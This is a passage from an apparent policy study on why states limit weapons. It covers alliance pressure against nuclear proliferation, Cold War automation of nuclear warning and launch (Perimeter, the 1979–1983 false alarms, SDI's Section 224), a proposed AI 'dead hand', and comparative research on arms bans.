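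Pressure may have drawbacks that these successes make harder to see. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) considers the unintended risks of such tools as well as their chances of success. In South Korea and West Germany, the effect of pressure is also hard to separate from that of reassurance, because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection while promising to maintain it.

### Sweden

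Sweden was not in an alliance, so no patron could threaten to end one. Its military began nuclear research in 1945, and in the 1950s its supreme commander wanted nuclear weapons to use against a Soviet invasion force. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation was prominent among the opponents. The government put off the decision and allowed research it described as preparation for defence against nuclear attack.

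The delay helped the opponents. Officers began to worry that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft and other conventional forces, public support fell, and an international treaty became more likely. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Dalton (2026) lists Sweden and Italy among the American allies and partners that considered a bomb and shelved the idea.

Sweden was officially neutral, but its armed forces had quiet contacts with NATO countries, and its leaders could reasonably expect American help against a Soviet attack. This expectation made it easier to give up nuclear weapons. It probably did not decide the matter by itself, because Sweden, unlike West Germany, had no treaty guarantee and no American troops on its soil.

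Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only very powerful states and weak states without a fully reliable security guarantee decide they need the bomb. Sweden belonged to the second group but did not build a bomb. Their theory may still be right about which states build bombs, but it does not explain why many states in the second group hold back.

### Governing coalitions

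Etel Solingen argues that nuclear restraint depends on how leaders plan to stay in power. For governing coalitions that rely on exports, foreign investment and access to world markets, a nuclear programme risks sanctions, frightens investors and gives the armed forces a larger share of the budget. Coalitions that rely on protected industries, state firms, the military and nationalist feeling have less to lose from isolation and may gain support by defying foreigners. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Solingen uses this difference to explain why most of East Asia gave up the bomb while several Middle Eastern governments sought it.

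Solingen doubts that alliances explain much. In a passage Narang quotes, she points out that defence pacts with a superpower did not stop Pakistan, North Korea and others from seeking nuclear weapons, and that Britain would not have built a bomb if alliances were decisive. In her view, an alliance encourages restraint mainly when the governing coalition already has reasons to welcome it.

Argentina and Brazil seem to support her argument. Both gave up their nuclear ambitions around 1990 while opening their economies, and neither relied on an American nuclear guarantee as West Germany did. But both had recently replaced military rule with civilian government, which could also explain the change.

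South Korea and Taiwan fit her theory less well. Both had export-led economies when they started their programmes, and both stopped under American pressure. Solingen can reply that they gave way because they depended on trade, while North Korea could refuse. But that makes her theory hard to distinguish from Miller's, in which dependent states fear sanctions. The timing slightly favours Miller's theory, because outward-looking governments were still starting programmes before the United States made its threats credible.

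Other critics emphasise individual leaders. Jacques Hymans, also cited by Narang, sees no consistent relationship between alliances and leaders' decisions to seek the bomb, because no leader can be confident that an ally will risk nuclear attack. A purely economic theory has difficulty explaining India, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 after several years of opening its economy.

Domestic politics can also turn against restraint while an alliance is still in force. Kim and Huffmon (2025) report that well over 60% of South Koreans support having their own nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* says that President Yoon Suk-yeol brought the debate to the presidential level in 2023, and that a joint declaration with the United States that year calmed the debate without ending it.

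Some people in Washington now ask whether a nuclear-armed ally would be so bad. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) think the case for nuclear-armed allies is extremely weak, partly because its supporters underestimate how hard the change would be for the United States to manage. If Washington stopped objecting, allies would lose one of their main reasons not to build nuclear weapons. According to War on the Rocks, South Korea, Poland and others could still lose American protection if they tried to build a bomb.

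### What could replace a fast decision

A nuclear guarantee can work from a distance because retaliation does not have to be immediate. If South Korea's enemies believe that the United States will strike back within a day, they have good reason not to attack, and South Korea does not need nuclear weapons of its own. But much of the pressure to automate comes from decisions that must be made very quickly. When a missile will arrive in five minutes, an ally can help only if it already has defences in place.

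The United States stations Patriot batteries in allied countries, but these can fire automatically. An ally that relies on them can avoid delegating firing decisions to its own machines, but it has to accept delegating them to American ones.

A guarantee could do more to relieve the pressure to automate retaliation. An ally that trusts its patron to respond after an attack has less reason to plan for launch on warning or to build machines that would strike back by themselves. Patrons can also make it safer for allies to decide slowly by providing hardened aircraft shelters, spare command posts and enough missiles to replace those lost in a first strike. In the earlier game, this support would raise the payoff to a state that refrains while its rival automates. If that payoff rose from 0 to more than 1, the state would do better to keep people in charge even when its rival did not.

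Patrons would also have trouble enforcing such a bargain. A bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which gave Washington time to discover South Korea's plans and threaten consequences. But an ally could remove a person from a firing decision with a software change. The United States may also have less reason to want its allies to hold back. It opposed allied bombs because they would have reduced its own control over nuclear war, but faster allied forces would often help it fight.

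### Who could restrain the patron

We cannot learn from the nuclear cases how to restrain the United States, which kept a large arsenal while persuading other states to forgo nuclear weapons. Alliance coercion works on states that would struggle without their ally, so it is much less useful to a junior ally. South Korea could threaten to expel American forces, but expelling them would probably hurt South Korea more than the United States.

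Allies control territory that the United States needs. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) cites a survey in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. The two countries hosted more than 60,000 American troops, and Lin-Greenberg suggests that their governments might refuse to let an ally use such weapons from their territory. A refusal seems more plausible in a distant war than during an attack on South Korea itself, when its government would be most reluctant to turn away help.

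Allied governments can also insist on approving particular attacks. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, members could object to targets, and France blocked some in Belgrade. This gave people in several capitals a say in the use of force, but only because commanders could wait for an answer.

Opposition within the patron state may matter more, though one firm's refusal has limited effect. Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, after employees protested, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Political promises are also fragile. ISSF observes that party divisions increasingly affect American arms control agreements, and that Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal showed how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

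### Whether allies slow automation down

Lin-Greenberg expects allies to make military AI harder to use, for practical reasons as much as moral ones. AI systems need large amounts of raw data, which even close allies hesitate to share because it can reveal how good their sensors are and where they fail. During the Vietnam War the United States withheld intelligence from South Vietnam, fearing that communist sympathisers would pass it on. An enemy could also insert false data through the ally with the weakest computer security and corrupt targeting across the alliance.

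Allies may trust AI systems to different degrees. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13% of Japanese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans and 40% of Poles. These figures are out of date because people's experience of AI has changed so much since then, but a commander whose government distrusts a system may still refuse to act on its advice.

These obstacles do not necessarily protect human control. Data problems and mistrust delay AI in general, including software that could help people make good decisions. Engineers can also solve data problems without anyone agreeing to limit automation. Lin-Greenberg presents them all as problems for allies to solve through measures such as formal data-sharing agreements.

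Faster warfare may weaken the consultation that lets allies restrain one another. Lin-Greenberg describes an American exercise in which a satellite or other space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship, and the network automatically sent another sensor to identify it. AI then chose the best platform for the attack and passed the target to a nearby destroyer. A single government might struggle to intervene in such a process, and several governments with different interests would find it harder, especially if the target were a mobile missile launcher about to disappear.

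Pressure to keep up with the strongest member has the same effect. In Kosovo many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or little training with them, so a handful of countries did most of the bombing. Members that lag in AI could face similar complaints about not doing their share. If an alliance plans around exchanging targets rapidly, a country that insists on having a person check each one may look unreliable.

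NATO appears to be speeding up decision support. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* describes a 2024 NATO video that presented AI as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making". In March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders find targets. The Atlantic Council has urged the Pentagon to involve allies more closely in its AI work.

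These examples concern software that informs people, and they do not show that NATO has handed over decisions to fire. The alliance also has principles for responsible use. The United States used its allies' dependence to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons, but with AI the same dependence gives them a reason to adopt American systems and to work at the speed those systems allow.

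## How far the superpowers automated nuclear decisions

A country can retaliate slowly only if its leaders and weapons survive the first attack. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was sure that its leaders and weapons would survive, because a missile could fly from one country to the other in about half an hour. Both governments automated much of the work that had to be done in that half hour, but on the available evidence, neither automated the decision to launch.

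### Half an hour, step by step

Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet missile forces, gave the Soviet timings in a 1992 interview. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon that draws on conversations with Soviet and American officials.

| Step | Time left before the first warhead lands |
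|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | about 30 minutes |
| Radar confirms where the missiles are heading | about 14 minutes |
| Last moment to send a launch order | about 1 minute 13 seconds |

With 13 seconds allowed for sending the order to every launch site and 60 seconds for readying the missiles, Soviet leaders had at most 12 minutes and 47 seconds to hear the warning, reach one another and decide. Korobushin thought this was more than enough, even if the decision took over ten minutes. But radar would confirm an attack only after the incoming missiles had completed more than half of their half-hour flight, so a government that wanted more time would have had to rely on satellite warnings alone.

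Missiles fired from submarines near the coast left much less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser. Odom's memo the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), records that a West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The report was a false alarm, but according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, it made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Ronald Reagan later complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

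Automation can relieve time pressure by replacing the people who decide, or by speeding up everything else so that they have longer to decide. The superpowers mostly did the second. Andrian Danilevich, a general who helped write Soviet nuclear strategy, told Hines and colleagues that Soviet missiles of the 1960s took five or six hours to fuel and arm, which encouraged plans to strike first. By about 1970, new missiles needed only a minute or two. The first warning radars gave five or ten minutes' notice, and satellites later gave more. Danilevich said that modern equipment gave a whole quorum of leaders time to meet, whereas earlier there might have been only one or two minutes to decide.

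### What machines did and what waited for people

In the American system, satellites and radars sent data to the computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that duty officers held a conference call when a signal looked suspicious, which happened 1,500 to 2,000 times a year. Fewer than 100 of these events a year looked as if they might threaten North America. A more serious signal brought in senior commanders. Only the third and highest kind of call, which nobody had ever convened, included the president.

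The Soviet system also forwarded some alarms automatically, but people had to take several further steps before a launch. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that in peacetime the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. After a credible alarm, the General Staff would call the political and military leaders, who could agree to send a "preliminary command". This switched on the channels for a launch order but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders chose whether to retaliate.

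Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and there were no Soviet radars near the United States to give Soviet leaders more time. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards firing while an attack was under way, but the procedure still allowed leaders to wait for the first explosions.

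Some of the people who built the system remembered it differently. Korobushin said the main aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and that they had achieved it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues that the basic plan was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Danilevich insisted that nobody seriously intended a first strike. Podvig's account seems the most reliable on what the procedure required, and it does not rule out Korobushin's, since Podvig accepts that the equipment made launch on warning technically possible. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, perhaps partly to keep opponents uncertain.

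The United States kept the option of launching on warning throughout the later Cold War, though officials generally said they did not depend on it. They did not have to, mainly because an attacker could not find all of the country's missile submarines. A president who doubted a warning could therefore wait and still retaliate.

### Commanders and coded locks

Waiting to retaliate is useless if the attack kills everyone who can give the order. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower addressed this by authorizing certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Under President Johnson, standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was killed or could not be found after an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968. No computer was involved, but officers who followed the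 original instructions would have been carrying out a decision made years earlier about a situation nobody had foreseen.

Coded locks add a human check on the use of nuclear weapons. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code held by higher authority. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were in the hands of allied forces. American missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s because the Navy worried that the codes might not reach them.

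The Soviet Union at first guarded against unauthorized launches by keeping warheads apart from missiles. According to Podvig, a separate organization stored the warheads, and early missiles stood on duty without them. The Soviet Union added locks only much later. The designers of a new command system in the 1970s aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

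Locks on nuclear weapons protect leaders against disobedient officers, but they also help an enemy who can kill those leaders. Pre-delegating launch authority guards against such an enemy by giving officers more freedom, which makes disobedience easier. An automatic launch system seemed to solve both problems because it would follow its instructions and could keep working after the people who wrote them were dead, but it would also follow those instructions if its sensors were wrong.

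### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw the pattern they expected of an all-out attack, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and that it was too widespread to look like a local fault. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive traces it to routine testing of an overworked computer system. Officers ended the alert after checking with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles.

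The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing but took longer to end. At 2.25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2.28 and the crews shut the engines down, but missiles kept appearing on the displays. Strategic Air Command saw 2,020 at 2.31. The Pentagon saw 200 at 2.37 and soon afterwards 220 more, all of which had supposedly already landed.

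By then every command post believed the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to the second level of conference call at 2.49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2.58, 33 minutes after the first warning, by which time a real missile would have landed.

A failing 47-cent computer chip caused the false alarm. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, and the chip put 2s into that number. Engineers restored the same computer setup to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings came back. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its conference call.

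Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown had some grounds for confidence, since the bombers never took off. Podvig is less confident. Officers at Strategic Air Command could see data directly from satellites and some radars, yet they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. Their checklists had no option for concluding that the machine was untrustworthy. If the display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, Podvig argues, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached it. The false numbers of 1980 were also absurd enough to arouse suspicion, and a better machine might make more believable mistakes.

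The third alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet computers processing satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States and, within minutes, several more. The report went up the chain of command automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had his crew check the equipment, and it seemed to be working. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. He reported the alarm as false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

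*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats the incident as a warning about relying on immature, partly automated systems. Podvig finds no sign that higher command centres were preparing to act, so the evidence does not support the popular version, in which Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. If they had acted, they would probably have gone no further than issuing the preliminary command and waiting for explosions, which never came. Petrov's judgement helped, but the procedure would have given others time to recognise the false alarm even if he had not.

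Other Soviet errors ended similarly. In January 1978 a radar commander ran a training programme for a visiting official without telling anyone, and the system reported a missile attack from China. The warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent about 30 command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

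Podvig lists the poor reputation of warning systems among the factors that kept the Soviet Union safe. Operators had seen so many faults that they expected more. This protection would disappear if the systems became reliable enough for people to stop doubting them. A system that raised a false alarm once in twenty years would be far more reliable than the one Petrov used, but the operators on duty might never have seen it fail.

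### Perimeter

Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders when ordinary communications had failed. Its rockets would fly over the country and transmit the order to missile silos, bypassing every command post in between. The United States already had a similar system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in which a person had to launch the rocket.

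In Podvig's account, a reserve command post could use Perimeter to order a launch on its own authority only if several conditions held. Leaders first had to send a preliminary command authorizing the post to act. The crew there then had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the system entered service in 1985, detected explosions by seismic shock, light and air pressure, and had three officers on duty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation instead describes a single man in a hidden bunker. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

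This arrangement could make a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, told Thompson (2009) that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could turn Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was a false alarm, caused by a flock of geese for example, the system would stand down. If the attack was real, someone would still retaliate, and explosions at home are much easier to confirm than launches on another continent. Another former insider, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the point was to cool down hotheads. These explanations came long afterwards from people with reason to defend the system, but they make sense, since leaders who expect their forces to avenge them have less need to fire first. The risk is that a few junior officers in a bunker would have had to judge whether their government still existed.

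Many writers call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and say it could launch by itself. The best evidence against this is a 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department responsible for the arms industry. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), also by Podvig, quotes him complaining that nobody had paid proper attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, top commanders would switch the system on in a crisis, and the Soviet Union would tell its adversary that it had done so. Belyakov is unlikely to have made this complaint if the system had already existed.

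The other evidence is testimony, and the witnesses contradict one another. Surikov said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets when sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or unreachable. He said the head of his institute and the Party secretary for the arms industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewers that such a system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button, although it would be switched on only in a crisis. Four days after Korobushin's interview, Danilevich said that the General Staff had considered the idea and rejected it as likely to cause an accidental nuclear war. A few minutes earlier, he had described rockets that would launch after an attack and signal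 the remaining weapons automatically.

Korobushin is probably the least reliable of these witnesses on this point. He mentioned the system while explaining why an American plan to target Soviet leaders would have been futile, and an automatic response makes that argument much stronger. Danilevich was taped, while the records of Korobushin and Surikov come from notes. Surikov's account also fits the memo, since he implied that Akhromeev rejected the trigger after becoming chief of staff in September 1984, and Belyakov was complaining the following year.

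Even so, the evidence that the Soviet Union deliberately refused full automation consists of one memo and a few elderly men's recollections. The memo does not cover the Soviet Union's last six years, after 1985. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reproduces a Russian news report that Perimeter has since been modernized, but does not settle how much of it is automatic. The Soviet Union probably never used a fully automatic mode, but this is not certain.

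### A defence with no time to ask

In the United States, the fiercest argument about automation was over missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engines burn brightly and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which supported the programme, explains that computers would have to gather data from heat sensors, track the missiles, tell each weapon where to aim, and then work out which missiles had survived the first shots.

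At a Senate hearing in 1984, officials acknowledged that a missile defence system built under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) might have to fire before anyone could consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, said that he had not told him. One SDI weapon under study, an X-ray laser, would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion, so firing it automatically could have meant using a nuclear weapon without the president's decision.

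Computer scientists argued mostly about whether the software would work. David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, saying that nobody could ever trust the programs without testing them in a real attack, when there would be no time to correct errors. Other panel members replied that groups of weapons could operate largely independently, so one error would not disable the whole system. Congress ordered a technical review from its Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded in 1988 that there was a significant chance the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. Parnas and the Office worried mainly that the defence would fail to stop an attack, while the senators also worried that it would fire when there was no attack.

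Congress dealt with the second danger in December 1987. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let strategic defences fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The post-boost phase is when the missile releases its warheads. Section 224 was still in the government's compilation of the law in February 2025.

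The rule is narrow. It does not cover nuclear retaliation or defences that hit warheads later in flight, and the decision need not be the president's. The text does not specify whether a person must approve each shot, so an officer might comply by authorising the whole system to fire for the next hour. A human would then be in the loop when the battle began but at best on the loop afterwards, supervising the system without approving each shot.

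Section 224 also required little sacrifice in 1987. The United States never fielded SDI's space weapons, so nobody had to choose between obeying the law and stopping a missile. The law is therefore good evidence of what Congress wanted, but it gives little reason to think the United States would have obeyed it under pressure.

Golden Dome could provide the missing test. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States that is to include orbiting interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase. Section 224 was written for this kind of weapon. Suppose a missile's boost phase lasts three minutes, sensors take 45 seconds to confirm its launch and rough direction, and an interceptor needs 90 seconds to reach it. That leaves 45 seconds for a person to decide whether to fire. An alert officer could press a button in that time but could hardly check whether the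 warning came from a satellite launch, a missile test or a computer fault.

An administration that found even this delay too long could ask Congress to change the law, or interpret it to allow approval in advance. It would have a better argument than Belyakov had for automatic retaliation, because shooting at a harmless rocket is much less dangerous than launching a nuclear strike. But Russia or China might take an unexplained interception for the start of an attack, especially in a crisis. The law could better preserve judgement if it required commanders to define beforehand what would count as an attack and how long any advance approval would last.

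### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American specialists on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between detection and impact so much that a president might not have time to decide and transmit an order. They proposed considering an AI system that would detect an attack, select from responses leaders had approved in advance, and direct American forces to carry them out.

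The worry about having too little time to decide is reasonable, and earlier critics of launch on warning shared it. But missile submarines remove much of the reason to respond within minutes. The remaining danger is that no leader survives to give the order, and Perimeter suggests that a surviving crew can handle that situation without a machine making the choice. The United States has also long used airborne command posts for this purpose.

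Approving responses in advance is a weaker form of human control than it sounds. The instructions that Johnson's predecessors and advisers had approved in advance could have led to an attack on China after a Soviet accident. Danilevich likewise said of Soviet planning that one may prepare a thousand scenarios and then face the thousand-and-first. AI systems have particular trouble with unforeseen situations because, as Su and colleagues note, there have been few nuclear crises to train them on.

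Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, supported military AI in almost every field but said in 2019 that he would hold back from using it in nuclear command. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes his later warning that using AI to combine many sources of data may give leaders false confidence in what they see. It also quotes the present head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to how the command interprets data. Governments have publicly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use, but a promise about the launch decision does not cover AI's influence on the information leaders use to make it.

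### Resisting pressure or keeping control

Soviet political leaders seem to have had little to do with the decision to reject automatic launch, so a desire to keep the power for themselves probably does not explain it. Danilevich remembered that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on nuclear use. He said the political leadership stopped asking about nuclear strategy after an alarming exercise in 1972. The Party had still kept nuclear weapons under tight central control from the beginning, and Podvig thinks it almost certain that even the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

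In Surikov's account, designers and officials from the arms industry supported the automatic trigger, and senior officers stopped it. Belyakov's complaint fits this division, since he also came from the arms industry. The officers would have had to operate the machine, and Danilevich said he objected because it could start a war by accident. If that was the officers' real reason, their situation was close to the game in which a state does best to refrain whatever its rival does, because a mistaken launch would lead to the state's own destruction.

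Distrust of the machines also explains the American choices better than a desire for personal control does. When Eisenhower feared that an attack could prevent retaliation, he gave some of his control to commanders who could question a false report. Congress insisted on a human decision for the SDI weapons even though it would never control them itself.

But neither side faced full competitive pressure. Perimeter was secret, so the United States could not have felt obliged to match it, and the United States had no automatic launch system for the Soviet Union to copy. Both could also guarantee retaliation in other ways. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet refusal is fairly good evidence that officers will reject a dangerous machine when they have a safer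 way to achieve the same aim.

AI may weaken both of these reasons for restraint. Better software could reduce false alarms, making an automatic response seem less reckless. Kimball, like Su and colleagues, warns that AI could help a rival find the mobile missiles and other weapons that allow a country to wait. A government that expected to lose those weapons in the first hour would have a stronger reason to automate than Akhromeev had when he rejected the automatic trigger.

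## Comparing many cases of restraint

The Soviet Union could have had several reasons for rejecting automatic retaliation, and most single cases of restraint are similarly hard to explain. Scholars have therefore compared limits on many weapons, looking for features that successful limits share and failed ones lack.

### What makes a weapon easier to give up

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews attempts to regulate weapons from poison to cluster bombs and identifies six traits that affect whether states accept limits. Effectiveness matters most. It can mean reaching enemies that other weapons cannot, or winning a war outright. Incendiary weapons, for example, can reach soldiers in fortified positions, and states have restricted them near civilians but still allow their use against troops. States also resist banning weapons they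 have already deployed widely, or weapons whose wounds military hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety makes a ban more likely, and novelty has had mixed effects. The sixth trait, disruptiveness, leads to many bans that then fail. In 1139 the Church banned the crossbow, which let a barely trained commoner kill a knight, but it was in widespread use within decades.

Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, looked only at bans and found eight factors that affect whether they succeed, which Scharre and Lamberth summarize. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, and less likely if the weapon has proved useful or does something no other weapon can. A ban also has a better chance if it is narrow and clear, an earlier treaty covers the weapon, the public supports the ban, and enough states join, including those that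 make the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth combine these ideas into two broader ones, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing, and threats to political order or to stability in a crisis. A government may want to keep a weapon but want even more for its enemies to go without it. Feasibility depends on four conditions. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, the ability to obey it in practice, and some way to see whether others are obeying. A limit is also more feasible when fewer states have to cooperate.

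Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet several states have kept them while nearly all have given up gas, because nuclear weapons are far more useful. But usefulness does not fully explain restraint. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them and spoils their aim, and most armies still do without it. Fear of retaliation against individual soldiers can also lead a state to give up a weapon. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found with one.

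The most extreme success in their survey is Japan's turn away from guns. After the Tokugawa rulers unified the country in 1603, they moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether or not they made guns, and ordered very few. Production fell to at most about 300 guns a year in a country with half a million samurai, and stayed low until American warships arrived in 1853. Restraint was highly feasible because one government controlled the whole supply. But Japan faced no foreign rival strong enough to make it regret the policy until those warships arrived, so the case provides little evidence about competitive pressure.

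### Simple bans and complicated rules

Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. States mostly kept the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, while the rules on bombing and submarines collapsed in wartime. The complicated missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a partial exception. They needed only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime rather than what it did in battle. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions look simple, but their definitions contain complicated exceptions.

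This pattern may arise partly because states choose simple bans for weapons they value less. Aircraft and submarines were too useful for most navies and air forces to give up, so governments settled for rules that let them keep using both. Military value could then explain both why the rules were complicated and why they failed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that total bans on these weapons might have worked, but France rejected the submarine ban that Britain proposed in 1921–22.

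Landmines allow a better comparison because states tried both detailed restrictions, in 1980, and a simple ban, in 1997. The ban achieved far more, though the states that joined it were mostly those that needed mines least, and five left when their needs changed. A simple rule probably helps states coordinate, but it cannot overcome a strong military incentive to use a weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to whether it succeeds. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, and they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which since 1985 has restricted exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. They think states comply mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind if they don't. Legal form may still affect how quickly a limit can end, since Finland could not leave the landmine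 ban as quickly as the United States dropped its own restrictions.

### When inspectors cannot tell what they are looking at

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study one part of feasibility more systematically. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. This depends on the technology's appearance, manufacturing process and place of deployment, and on how quickly its owners can convert it to military use. Their second variable is integration, the number of different uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because inspectors will also learn about much else.

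They tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform in the modern era. This gave them 24 technologies but 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time.

| | Technology with few uses | Technology with many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
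| Hard to tell from civilian versions | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements usually needed narrow terms or close inspection | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no agreements |

The exception in the bottom right is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective verification.

The technologies that changed category are the most useful evidence, because the rivals stayed the same. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both kinds of rocket, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and still used open launch pads, while missiles sat in underground silos. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman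 and Coe had earlier attributed the agreements that followed to better satellites. Both changes probably mattered, since counting silos from space is useful only if a silo reliably indicates a missile.

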